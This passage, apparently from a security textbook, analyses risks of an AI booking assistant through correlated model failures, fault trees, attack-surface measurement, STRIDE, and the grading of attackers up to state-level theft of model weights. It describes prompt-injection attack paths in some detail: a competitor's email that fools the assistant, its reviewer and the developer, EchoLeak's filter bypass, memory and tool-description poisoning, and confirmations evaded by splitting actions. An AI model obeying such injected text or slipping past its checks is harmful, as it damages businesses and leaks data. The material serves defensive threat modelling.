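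More recently, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for ways to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, correcting for how likely other models were to choose each question's wrong answers. A score of zero is the level expected by chance, and one is the maximum.

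To predict which pairs of models would share errors, they asked the models 100 unrelated, open-ended questions and compressed the answers together. Texts that share patterns compress better together, so this roughly measures how differently the models write. They removed the part of the measure that came only from how often each character appeared. Shared failure was 0.167 among the least diverse pairs and 0.086 among the most diverse. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed shared failure, which was 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

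The right kind of diversity was associated with about half as much shared failure, though the most diverse pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning), but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team built from diverse models makes fewer mistakes.

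None of these experiments gives a miss rate for the booking assistant's reviewer. They mostly measure how models answer exam questions, whereas the reviewer checks database commands, which may be easier than writing them. But the experiments give the developer good reason not to assume by default that failures are independent.

### When discarding answers helped

In some tasks, simple measures make errors independent enough for voting to work. The clearest example is a million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved by voting, even though every vote came from the same model. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because if each run contained about ten errors, a model that repeated a quarter of them could still have produced no overlap.

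The full run did show some dependence. When the researchers used a program that repaired badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence predicted. They found that a badly formatted or very long answer often meant the model had become confused. Beyond about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the error rate rose from roughly one in a thousand to about one in ten.

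So they discarded such answers and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, because few answers were affected, but it greatly reduced how often both votes on a move were wrong. One move still needed 18 votes, for no obvious reason. The researchers suggest that rewording the question between votes might help with moves like this.

### The booking tree recalculated

Suppose the developer tested the reviewing model on wrong commands written by hand, and it missed 20% of them. It may miss more of the assistant's errors, because a similar model could make the same misreading. If it misses 60% of those, the risk per request triples. The developer may also read commands less carefully when they are marked as reviewed. If that raises the developer's miss rate to 80% for commands the reviewing model has passed, the two effects together make the risk eight times the original estimate.

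| Assumption | Reviewing model misses | Developer misses | Risk per request | Expected losses in 2,000 requests | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checks are independent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.00018 | 0.36 | 30% |
| The reviewing model shares the assistant's errors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00054 | 1.08 | 66% |
| The developer also trusts the reviewing model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.00144 | 2.88 | 94% |

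The expected number of losses without the checks is six. With the original figures, the two checks together cut that number by a factor of almost 17, but in the last row they only halve it.

Dependence between the checks can explain only part of the increase. If the miss rates were 0.2 and 0.3, at most 20% of wrong commands could get past both checks, and the risk could not exceed 0.0006. The rest comes from measuring the checks under the wrong conditions. The reviewing model was tested on someone else's errors, and the developer was tested without a reviewer to rely on.

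Under the original assumptions, the two checks would stop between five and six wrong commands in 2,000 requests. Under those in the last row of the table, they would stop only about three. A developer who saw fewer blocked commands in the log might conclude that the assistant was improving, when more of its errors were getting through.

A better test would use the assistant's own mistakes. The developer could collect wrong commands from trial runs on a copy of the database and give them to the reviewing model. Any that the model passes could then be mixed with ordinary requests in Telegram, with the same "reviewed" label, to measure how many the developer approves. This is practical because both checks miss errors often enough for the misses to be counted. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the much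 lower failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

### An attacker as a common cause

Accidental errors include both hard and easy cases, but an attacker who can produce hard cases at will can send only those. In the first table, both checks miss 15% of all wrong commands and 72% of the hard ones. Against such an attacker, the miss rate therefore rises from 15% to 72%, even though neither check has become worse.

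An attacker can also write one input that defeats several checks. Suppose a competitor emails the booking business, posing as a client, and writes that fourteen paid bookings are duplicates and that the developer has already agreed to remove them. The assistant treats the email as true and prepares the deletion. The reviewing model reads the same email as background and passes the command because it matches. The developer then sees "delete 14 duplicate bookings, reviewed" in Telegram and approves. The competitor did not have to deceive the developer directly, because the assistant had restated the false claim as a routine summary.

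If the reviewing model is also Claude, the competitor can buy access to the same model and test different wordings before sending anything. Failed attempts may also do the competitor little harm. If each email has a 5% chance of getting past every check, and the attempts are independent, twenty emails have a 64% chance of at least one success. An analyst should therefore treat checks that read the same untrusted text as a single check when the threat source is an attacker, unless tests with deliberately hostile inputs show otherwise.

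### Using different kinds of check

Hardware engineers had already learned that copies of a component can share a weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They write that designers of critical hardware look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, and that software may need an equivalent. For the booking business, this means asking what each check reads and what could make it wrong.

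Some changes only alter the information each check receives. The reviewing model could look up the bookings itself and never see the customer's email. An attacker could then influence it only through the command, which leaves much less room for persuasion. The developer could see the customers' names and payments before learning the reviewing model's verdict. Both checks would still rely on judgement, but no longer on the same account of events.

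The developer can make a more fundamental change by fixing the assistant's permissions, giving it a database account that cannot delete paid bookings. The database applies this rule using the payment record and not the email, so the email's wording cannot affect the result. The rule can fail if the developer sets it up wrongly or the payment record is out of date, but those causes have little to do with why a language model misreads an instruction.

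If the rule fails to stop one in a hundred of the wrong commands that get past the other checks, the risk per request falls from 0.00144 to 0.0000144, or about one in 69,000. A second reviewing model that missed 90% of those same commands would reduce it only to about 0.0013.

The assistant must also be unable to bypass the permission. At present, an attacker who controlled the assistant could read the credentials file in its working folder and use it to log in to the live database without going through the restricted account, so one hostile email would again defeat every check. The developer has to move the file somewhere the assistant cannot access before counting the permission as independent.

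Permissions work only for limits that the developer can state exactly. A rule can protect paid bookings, but it can't detect a misleading email to a customer. That still requires a person or a model that understands the message, and the reviewer's miss rate must be measured on errors the assistant makes.

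## Mapping the attack surface

The developer could add the competitor's email about duplicate bookings to the fault tree as a basic event, but only after thinking of it. Mapping the attack surface is a more systematic way to find such openings, because the analyst lists every point an outsider could use, even if no attack on it is known.

### Measuring the surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft first used the idea informally to compare versions of Windows. He listed features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, weighted each by how likely attackers were to use it, and added up the weights. He and two colleagues scored seven versions this way, and the totals matched the general opinion of how secure each was.

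In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe trying the same method on Linux. Howard and his colleagues had relied on their own knowledge of Windows to choose the weights. Manadhata and Wing found no systematic way to choose them, so they replaced the expert's list with a definition.

Their definition covers a system's methods (the functions in its code), its channels (the connections through which others communicate with it) and the data items it shares with the outside, such as files. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside and an exit point if it sends data out. Data can also arrive indirectly, for example when an attacker writes to a file that the system reads later. The attack surface consists of the entry and exit points, channels and data items that an attacker can use to send data into the system or receive data from it.

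Each of these resources counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if the attacker needs more access to use it. With d for damage potential and e for effort, the measurement is three sums, one each for methods m, channels c and data items i:

Attack surface = ⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

A method's damage potential depends on its privileges, since an attacker who takes it over can do anything the method is permitted to do. Effort means the access rights the attacker must first acquire.

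Suppose the booking developer used to read support emails in an ordinary mail program, then handed the job to the assistant. The scores below are invented. Damage ranges from 1 (the method only displays text) to 5 (it can run any command). Effort is 1 if anyone can use the method, 2 if it requires a customer account and 5 if it requires the developer's own account.

| Method | Effort | Damage before | Ratio before | Damage with the assistant | Ratio with the assistant |
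|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a support email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Load a web page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Read a customer's profile | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Carry out the developer's command | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 13.5 |

The total for methods almost quadruples because text from the emails, pages and profiles now reaches an agent with a shell. The text still comes from the same people over the same channels.

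The size of the increase means little, because the total would rise almost elevenfold if the developer scored full command access at 50 instead of 5. Manadhata and Wing accept that the scores are subjective, and they use the measurement only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. They also prove, without relying on scores, that if a new version only adds resources to the old one, every potential attack on the old version remains and new ones appear. A developer who installs another plugin should therefore expect a larger attack surface, however well the plugin is written.

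A large attack surface means that attackers can probably exploit a program's vulnerabilities with less effort and more damage, not that the program has many of them. The measurement also leaves out the attacker's skill and resources, so it would be the same for an amateur and an intelligence service.

### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Before scoring entry points, a security team has to find them, usually with a data flow diagram. The diagram shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the system, the processes that handle the data, the places that store it, and an arrow for every flow between them. The team then draws trust boundaries, which mark where data or commands pass between parts trusted to different degrees.

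```
Customer ---email---> ¦ ---> Assistant ---command---> ¦ ---> Live database
                              |     ^
                        saves |     | recalls
                              v     |
                              Memory

¦ = trust boundary
```

Arrows that cross a boundary deserve the closest attention. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents. They would add a boundary to this diagram between memory and the current session. A note in memory looks like the assistant's own work, but it may repeat text from a stranger's email.

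The team then checks each element against STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example in the booking business |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A thief sends the assistant orders from the developer's Telegram account |
| Tampering: changing data or code | A customer alters the price stored with a booking |
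| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies asking for a cancellation, and the log shows only that the assistant made it |
| Information disclosure: revealing data | The assistant emails one customer's records to another |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | A flood of emails uses up the assistant's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | A stranger who may only send email gets the assistant to run a shell command |

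Agents make some of these threats harder to handle. For instance, an agent that controls a computer usually acts with all of its user's permissions, so no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the user took an action. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports this as a common weakness of such agents.

STRIDE works less well for the model itself. An analyst who sees an arrow labelled "email" will treat the email as data and ask whether someone could forge, alter or read it. But in the last row of the table, the email is neither forged nor altered, and the attack works because the model follows the instructions in it.

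### Instructions and data in one input

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker types instructions to the model. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or the notes that accompany a piece of software.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the query separately from data such as a customer's name, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data as firmly. Microsoft also notes that training a model to be helpful and compliant makes it easier to manipulate.

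Model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over the output of a tool. But the model ranks a piece of text only by its label, which the surrounding software assigns. If that software copies a summary of a customer's email into the system prompt, the customer's claims get the same priority as the developer's instructions.

Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the software around a model can affect whether it refuses malicious requests. GPT-4o on its own clearly refused every request in the set. It refused 93.3% when the researchers moved the user's goal into the system prompt, and 53.3% when they also had it act step by step and read a running record of events. The requests came from the user, not from a stranger's email, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the weights never changed, so a test of the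 model alone would have missed the whole effect.

An injection doesn't have to look like text either. Shahriar and colleagues cite an attack that changed the pixels of a web page too slightly for people to notice. It succeeded more than 96% of the time against five agents that read the page as an image.

For these reasons, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of the attack surface of agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted author of code, whose output other software must check before anything runs. It also lists the weights among the parts that the whole system has to trust. These positions are compatible because tampering with the weights would undermine everything else, but a model with intact weights might still act on a hostile email.

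### Ways in at each stage of the life cycle

Attackers can also reach a model long before it is deployed. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) follow a model through data collection, training and deployment, and ask at each stage what an attacker could change and for how long. The table extends their stages to agents.

| Stage | What the attacker changes | Example | When it takes effect |
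|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Training data | Publishing pages that a model maker will collect | Once a model has trained on them |
| Training | Data on its way into the model | Compromising the software that varies the training examples | Once training ends |
| Storage and release | Weights | Replacing the model file with an altered copy | Often when a chosen trigger appears |
| Installation | Plugins and tool descriptions | Publishing a useful plugin with hidden instructions | When the agent selects or runs it |
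| Use | Prompts, retrieved documents, web pages, tool results | Sending an email | Usually at once |
| Between sessions | Memory | Getting the agent to save a false note | When the agent recalls it |
| Between agents | Messages | Taking over one agent in a team | When another agent acts on its message |
| Retraining | Saved conversations | Feeding a model false claims that its maker later trains on | In the next version |

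Changes made during training can be hard to find afterwards. If an attacker alters the examples only as the model reads them, the stored dataset stays clean and inspecting it reveals nothing. In one study that Shahriar and colleagues cite, poisoning just 0.01% of the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer was enough to shift its behaviour measurably. The booking developer can do little about such tampering beyond choosing a supplier. The same is true of the theft of weights, which is a matter for the supplier's own security.

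Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. An agent chooses a tool by reading a short description that the tool's author wrote. That description goes into the model's input, so an attacker can hide an instruction there without writing any harmful code. On one benchmark covering 45 real tool servers, this worked up to 72.8% of the time. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. A tool can also be harmless when someone inspects it and become harmful later.

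An attacker may not need special access to corrupt an agent's memory. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack in which an ordinary user asked an agent carefully chosen questions until it saved misleading records, which it later used when serving another user. The agent saved the records in 98.2% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded in 76.8%.

Because of these delays, a team has to identify both where an attack enters and where it takes effect. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded both for 284 attacks. Most often, the attack entered through a tool description and took effect when the agent selected or used the tool (33 attacks). The second most common route was outside content that the agent acted on immediately (28 attacks). Of the 34 attacks that poisoned memory or retrieved documents, 31 took effect only when the agent looked the material up. A scan of each incoming email would probably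 miss an instruction that makes sense only alongside a note saved three weeks earlier.

Several public catalogues can help a team check its map for omissions. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition separates generative models from predictive ones. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes the steps of an attack from the attacker's side, with techniques for each. OWASP, a software security foundation, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first is hijacking an agent's goal. The list also includes the misuse of people's trust in an agent, a risk that an analyst using STRIDE could easily miss.

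A catalogue of attacks is a poor starting point, though, because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, a team has to analyse its whole product again for each attack. They recommend first recording what each vulnerability would let an attacker read or change, then comparing that record with as many attacks as necessary. A catalogue may also include threats that nobody has demonstrated. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the known threats to agents with those that researchers have tested on working systems.

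### The booking assistant's entry and exit points

The developer can now list every place from which text reaches the assistant.

| Entry point | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Telegram messages | The developer, or anyone who takes over the account |
| Support emails | Anyone |
| Web pages | Anyone whose page the assistant opens |
| Names and notes in the database | Any customer |
| Error logs | Anyone who can make the website record an error |
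| Files and code packages in the workspace | The developer and the authors of outside code |
| Plugins and their descriptions | The plugins' authors |
| Long-term memory | The assistant, repeating anything above |

Emails and web pages are obvious places for an attacker to plant text. Error logs are easy to forget because a machine writes them, but they often include what a visitor typed. The developer regularly asks the assistant why a customer is getting errors, so a visitor who causes an error on purpose can choose some of the words the assistant reads. Shahriar and colleagues cite a study of agents that manage computer systems, in which text planted in this kind of record misled agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 90% of attempts on average.

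The assistant has six exit points: it can send emails, send Telegram messages, request web pages, run shell commands, edit files and save notes to memory. A web request counts as an exit because the address can carry information to whoever runs the site. Shell commands are the broadest exit, since they can change the live database, deploy code or send data anywhere on the internet.

Outsiders can influence seven of the eight entry points without taking over the developer's account. Everything the assistant reads goes into the same model, which can use every tool, so each of the seven connects to each of the six exits, making 42 possible paths. Most of these paths would not exist in an ordinary program, where the code that displays a customer's name has no connection to the code that deploys the website.

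Dehghantanha draws such paths as a graph. Each arrow shows the attacker's technique and the condition it requires, so it is easier to see where a safeguard could break the path. One path in the booking business runs from an email to the credentials file to a web request. Another runs from a customer's name in the database, through a routine look-up of new sign-ups, to a shell command. A slower one starts on a web page, passes through a note in memory, and ends weeks later with a change to the website's code.

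Some attackers can exploit ordinary faults in the software around the model, such as passing text to the operating system unchecked, without having to manipulate the model. Shahriar and colleagues describe a search of 20 open-source agents in which researchers found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities of this sort.

### What a complete path needs

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read something the attacker wrote, have access to valuable data, and have a way to send it out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For example, an assistant that reads hostile emails but has no access to secrets has nothing to leak, and an attacker can't instruct an assistant to send secrets if it never reads text from strangers.

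Sabotage needs less than data theft because no data has to get back to the attacker. If the attacker wants paid bookings to disappear, the way out is the command that deletes them from the database.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a complete attack path through Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attack began with an email to an employee. It contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter for injected prompts would not recognise them. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material, then followed the instructions and put some of that material into the address of an image. The image loaded automatically,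 which sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Microsoft had restricted which sites such images could come from. The researchers bypassed this restriction by routing the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the permitted list. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The case shows that the path can work in a real product, but not how often attackers use such paths.

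An attacker can also get into a system and still fail to achieve their goal. Shahriar and colleagues report on the WASP benchmark, in which simple injected prompts diverted web agents from their task in up to 86% of cases, but the agents carried out the attacker's whole plan in only 17%. WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence". It is poor protection, because an agent that gets better at its legitimate work will probably also get better at finishing the attacker's.

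The same gap makes published success rates hard to compare, since one study may count an attack as successful once the agent has read the text, and another only once data has left the system. For the booking business, the relevant figure is the share of attempts that reach an exit.

### Which entry points researchers have tested

Shahriar and colleagues counted the entry points in 74 papers on attacks against agents. A paper could use several.

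| Entry point | Papers |
|---|---|
| User's messages and system prompt | 42 (56.8%) |
| Tool responses | 24 |
| Web pages, screens and files that the agent observes | 20 |
| Retrieved documents | 17 |
| Messages between agents | 5 |
| The agent's own review of its work | 0 |

They attribute the first row's lead largely to convenience, because researchers can test a chat message without building tools, memory or a team of agents. In the booking business, that row's entry point is the hardest for outsiders to reach, since only the developer talks to the assistant directly.

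The gaps are wider in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare products. Of 25 papers that provide benchmarks, 14 cover tool responses, one covers long-term memory and none covers messages between agents. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can resist attacks through its memory.

Other reviewers divide up the literature differently. Truong-Le and colleagues counted separate attacks instead of papers and found that the largest group, 70 of 284, targeted tools and their descriptions. Baek and colleagues looked only at 22 studies that had published their code, prompts or data. Most of the evidence in those studies concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually against a single agent. Less of it concerned people working with agents or attacks that unfold over a long time. All of these counts measure what researchers chose to study, so a developer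 can use them to see which parts of the map rest on little evidence, but not to predict where the next attack will come from.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

The most obvious defence is to stop hostile text before the model acts on it. A developer can add a second model that screens emails for injected instructions, put markers around outside text, or tell the assistant to ignore commands in emails. These measures are easy to add and leave the assistant's abilities intact.

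Some defences barely work even against known attacks. In one benchmark of tool-using agents, safety instructions in the prompt lowered the attackers' success rate by 1.22 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In another test, agents clicked, on average, 86% of the time on pop-up windows that a person would have dismissed, and telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help.

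Better filters can score very well on a fixed collection of attacks, but that score is weak evidence that they would stop someone who rewrites an email until it gets through. Testing a defence properly requires an adaptive attack, in which the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to beat it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports such a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). The researchers used automated search and human testers, and could refine each attack against the particular defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. In an earlier study that Shahriar and colleagues cite, adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defences tested on agents.

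These attackers knew the defence and could make many attempts, whereas the booking developer's competitor may not know which filter is in place and might give up after a few emails. Filters may still be useful against careless attackers. But the results show what a determined attacker can do, so a developer should not put the success rate from a defence's own publication into a fault tree.

Evidence on defences in general is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack, and in 382 nobody had tested whether it worked. Of the 278 tested cases, they rated 32 as strong, 107 as partial and 139 as limited. The ratings involve judgement and cover only the conditions of each test. Even so, strong ratings in roughly one in nine tested cases is a low proportion, especially as many of the tests did not involve an attacker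 who adapted to the safeguard.

### Removing paths

A complete path is an AND gate because it needs the hostile text, the valuable access and the way out. A filter makes the hostile text less likely to get through, but a persistent attacker can raise the odds again by rewording the email. If the developer removes the access or the way out, the path is blocked however the email is worded.

The developer has to remove it completely. The restriction has to apply to everything the assistant runs, because if only the browser's web requests were blocked, the assistant could make the same request from the shell. One way to do this is to allow connections only to the email service, Telegram, the model's supplier and the booking servers. The developer also has to check each permitted destination, because in EchoLeak a service on the permitted list passed the data on.

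Another change is to split the assistant into two agents. The first reads emails but has no shell, memory or credentials. It passes on only a booking number and one of a few fixed requests, such as "cancel" or "change the date". The second has the tools but never receives the email. A stranger's sentence can then no longer become a shell command, because the first agent can't pass on free text. The competitor could still get the first agent to send "cancel" for fourteen bookings, so an ordinary program has to check that each request came from the customer who made the booking.

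Splitting off the email alone leaves most of the map unchanged. The number of paths that start with an email falls from six to one, the reply, and the total falls from 42 to 37. Web pages, customers' names and error logs still reach the agent with the shell. The developer would have to split off each of them too, or restrict the exits they share.

Checking commands one at a time does not replace mapping the attack surface. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack on an agent that controlled a desktop computer. A series of individually harmless steps ended with the attacker's code running inside a locked-down environment, so checking each action separately would not have revealed the attack. Asking a person to confirm risky actions also failed when the model judged which actions were risky, because splitting an action into smaller steps kept the confirmation request from appearing.

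Removing paths also takes away useful abilities that filtering leaves in place. An assistant that can't open arbitrary web pages can't look up an unfamiliar error message, and one that never sees a customer's email can't notice that the customer is describing a fault in the website. On a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, Shahriar and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks when defences made them harder to attack. This trade-off may be why developers and researchers prefer filters. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 86% aimed to prevent or detect attacks and 11% to contain the damage. Only 16 were for repairing the system or recovering afterwards.

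For the booking business, it makes sense to first remove the paths that end in the credentials file or in a deletion of paid bookings, since the developer doesn't need them, and then use filters on the rest. At least the path from a customer's email to the reply has to stay open. The developer can keep other customers' records away from the agent that writes the reply and hold unusual replies for approval.

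## Grading what an attacker can do

To decide which of the booking assistant's 42 possible attack paths to close first, the developer also has to judge who could complete them.

Grading an attacker means judging their capability, access, knowledge and intent. Capability means skill, money, time and staff. Access is what the attacker can reach before the attack begins, which differs between an outsider, a customer and an insider. An attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so a single label such as "sophisticated" obscures these differences.

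| Threat source | Capability | Access | Knowledge | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | One person, a few days | Customer account and support email | What any user can see | Free bookings or other customers' data |
| Competitor | Enough money to hire a professional for weeks | Can pose as a client | Can study and rehearse on a copy of the assistant | To damage this business |
| Opportunistic outsider | One person, little time per target | Public web pages | Nothing about this business | To exploit any agent that reads the page |

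Researchers grade an attacker's knowledge of an AI model on a range from black-box to white-box. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate which small change to an input will alter the output most. An attacker may know more about some parts of a system than others. Anyone can read OpenClaw's source code, but Claude's weights are private, so the competitor has full knowledge of the software around the model but only black-box access to the model itself.

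### Scoring the attacker or scoring the attack

SP 800-30, the NIST guide from which Van hamme and colleagues took their threat sources, rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting on separate scales from very low to very high. An adversary at the top of the capability scale has very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, and can mount several coordinated attacks and keep them going. One at the bottom has limited resources, expertise and opportunities. The scales are quick to use, but two analysts can easily disagree about whether a competitor's capability is low or moderate.

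The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, grades the attack instead of the person. Under version 3.1 of its evaluation manual, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. An attack that totals 0 to 9 points requires only "basic" attack potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more requires potential beyond "high".

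Here is how two attacks on the booking assistant might score. The points for each answer come from the manual, but the answers are invented.

| Factor | Customer emails a prompt injection copied from the internet | Competitor's hired expert rehearses on a copy of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
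| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 3 (basic) | 14 (moderate) |

Because evaluators add the points, time can make up for a lack of skill. An expert who needs a month and a proficient attacker who needs two months both score 10 on the first two rows. Small changes can also affect the rating. If the expert finished in two weeks, the total across all rows would fall to 12 and the attack would need only enhanced-basic potential.

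The Common Criteria score suits a product that a laboratory can take apart and attack. An AI company protecting a model from theft has to consider burglary, bribery and hacking together, by attackers who may plan for years.

### RAND's five grades of operation

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, built a scale for that problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They focused on the weights because these combine everything that makes a frontier model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power.

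The scale grades operations by *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
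| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access with far fewer resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
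| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The resources define each grade, and the names in the second column are only examples. Each grade also includes the capabilities of all lower grades. The EU Code of Practice describes a non-state external threat in almost the same terms as the part of OC3 that covers outside attackers.

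An attacker's grade can change from one operation to the next. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. A company should therefore consider how much a state would spend on stealing its model, as well as how much the state could spend.

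### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, concrete routes by which someone could get closer to a model's weights. They looked for real cases of each and found them for the vast majority. They then estimated how likely a single operation of each grade would be to carry out each vector successfully:

- 1: up to 20%
- 2: 20% to 40%
- 3: 40% to 60%
- 4: 60% to 80%
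- 5: more than 80%

The vectors fall into nine categories. This table gives one example from each.

| Category and number of vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
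| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting faulty code in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Getting a prompt to trigger code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
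| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Nevo and colleagues treat a vector as feasible for a grade if it scores above 1. By that rule, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible at OC1, 15 at OC2, 29 at OC3, 37 at OC4 and all 38 at OC5. The largest increase is from OC2, a lone professional, to OC3, a criminal syndicate or insider. Nine vectors score 1 at every grade up to OC3, although Nevo and colleagues count eight in their text.

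Social engineering and candidate placement both exploit people, but their scores vary with the attacker's capability in very different ways. In social engineering, the attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password or other access. Even an amateur has a 40% to 60% chance of success, because one convincing message may be enough. At OC3 the chance is above 80%, so a state's extra money can add little.

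In candidate placement, the attacker gets someone hired by the company. The method has at most a 20% chance of success up to OC3, 40% to 60% at OC4, and more than 80% at OC5. This is probably because the attacker needs a person with real qualifications, a background that survives checks, and the patience to do the job until they gain useful access. An intelligence service can supply such a person, but a gang with several months and $1 million would struggle to.

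The researchers expect seven attack vectors to change quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. AI could bring some of these within reach of less capable attackers.

An analyst cannot put one of these percentages into a fault tree as the probability of theft, because a success means only that the attacker got closer to the weights. If a theft required three independent steps with a 70% chance each, it would succeed about 34% of the time. The percentages are also for attacks on an average technology company with widely available protection. For a vector meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the percentage is for a company that has that defence.

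### From a grade of attacker to a required defence

Each grade of attacker has a matching *security level*, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The standard for SL5 is weaker, which is that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

Nevo and colleagues first assigned each defence against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Social engineering scores 3 at OC1, so SL1 already requires multifactor authentication. Candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against planted employees belong in SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with their experts, because defences interact and a company needs backups for those that fail.

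| Level | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews, email security tools | None specified |
| SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity | Four |
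| SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network (except in production use), formal verification of key hardware | Eight |

The levels are cumulative. Layers that all trust the same employee's login count as one.

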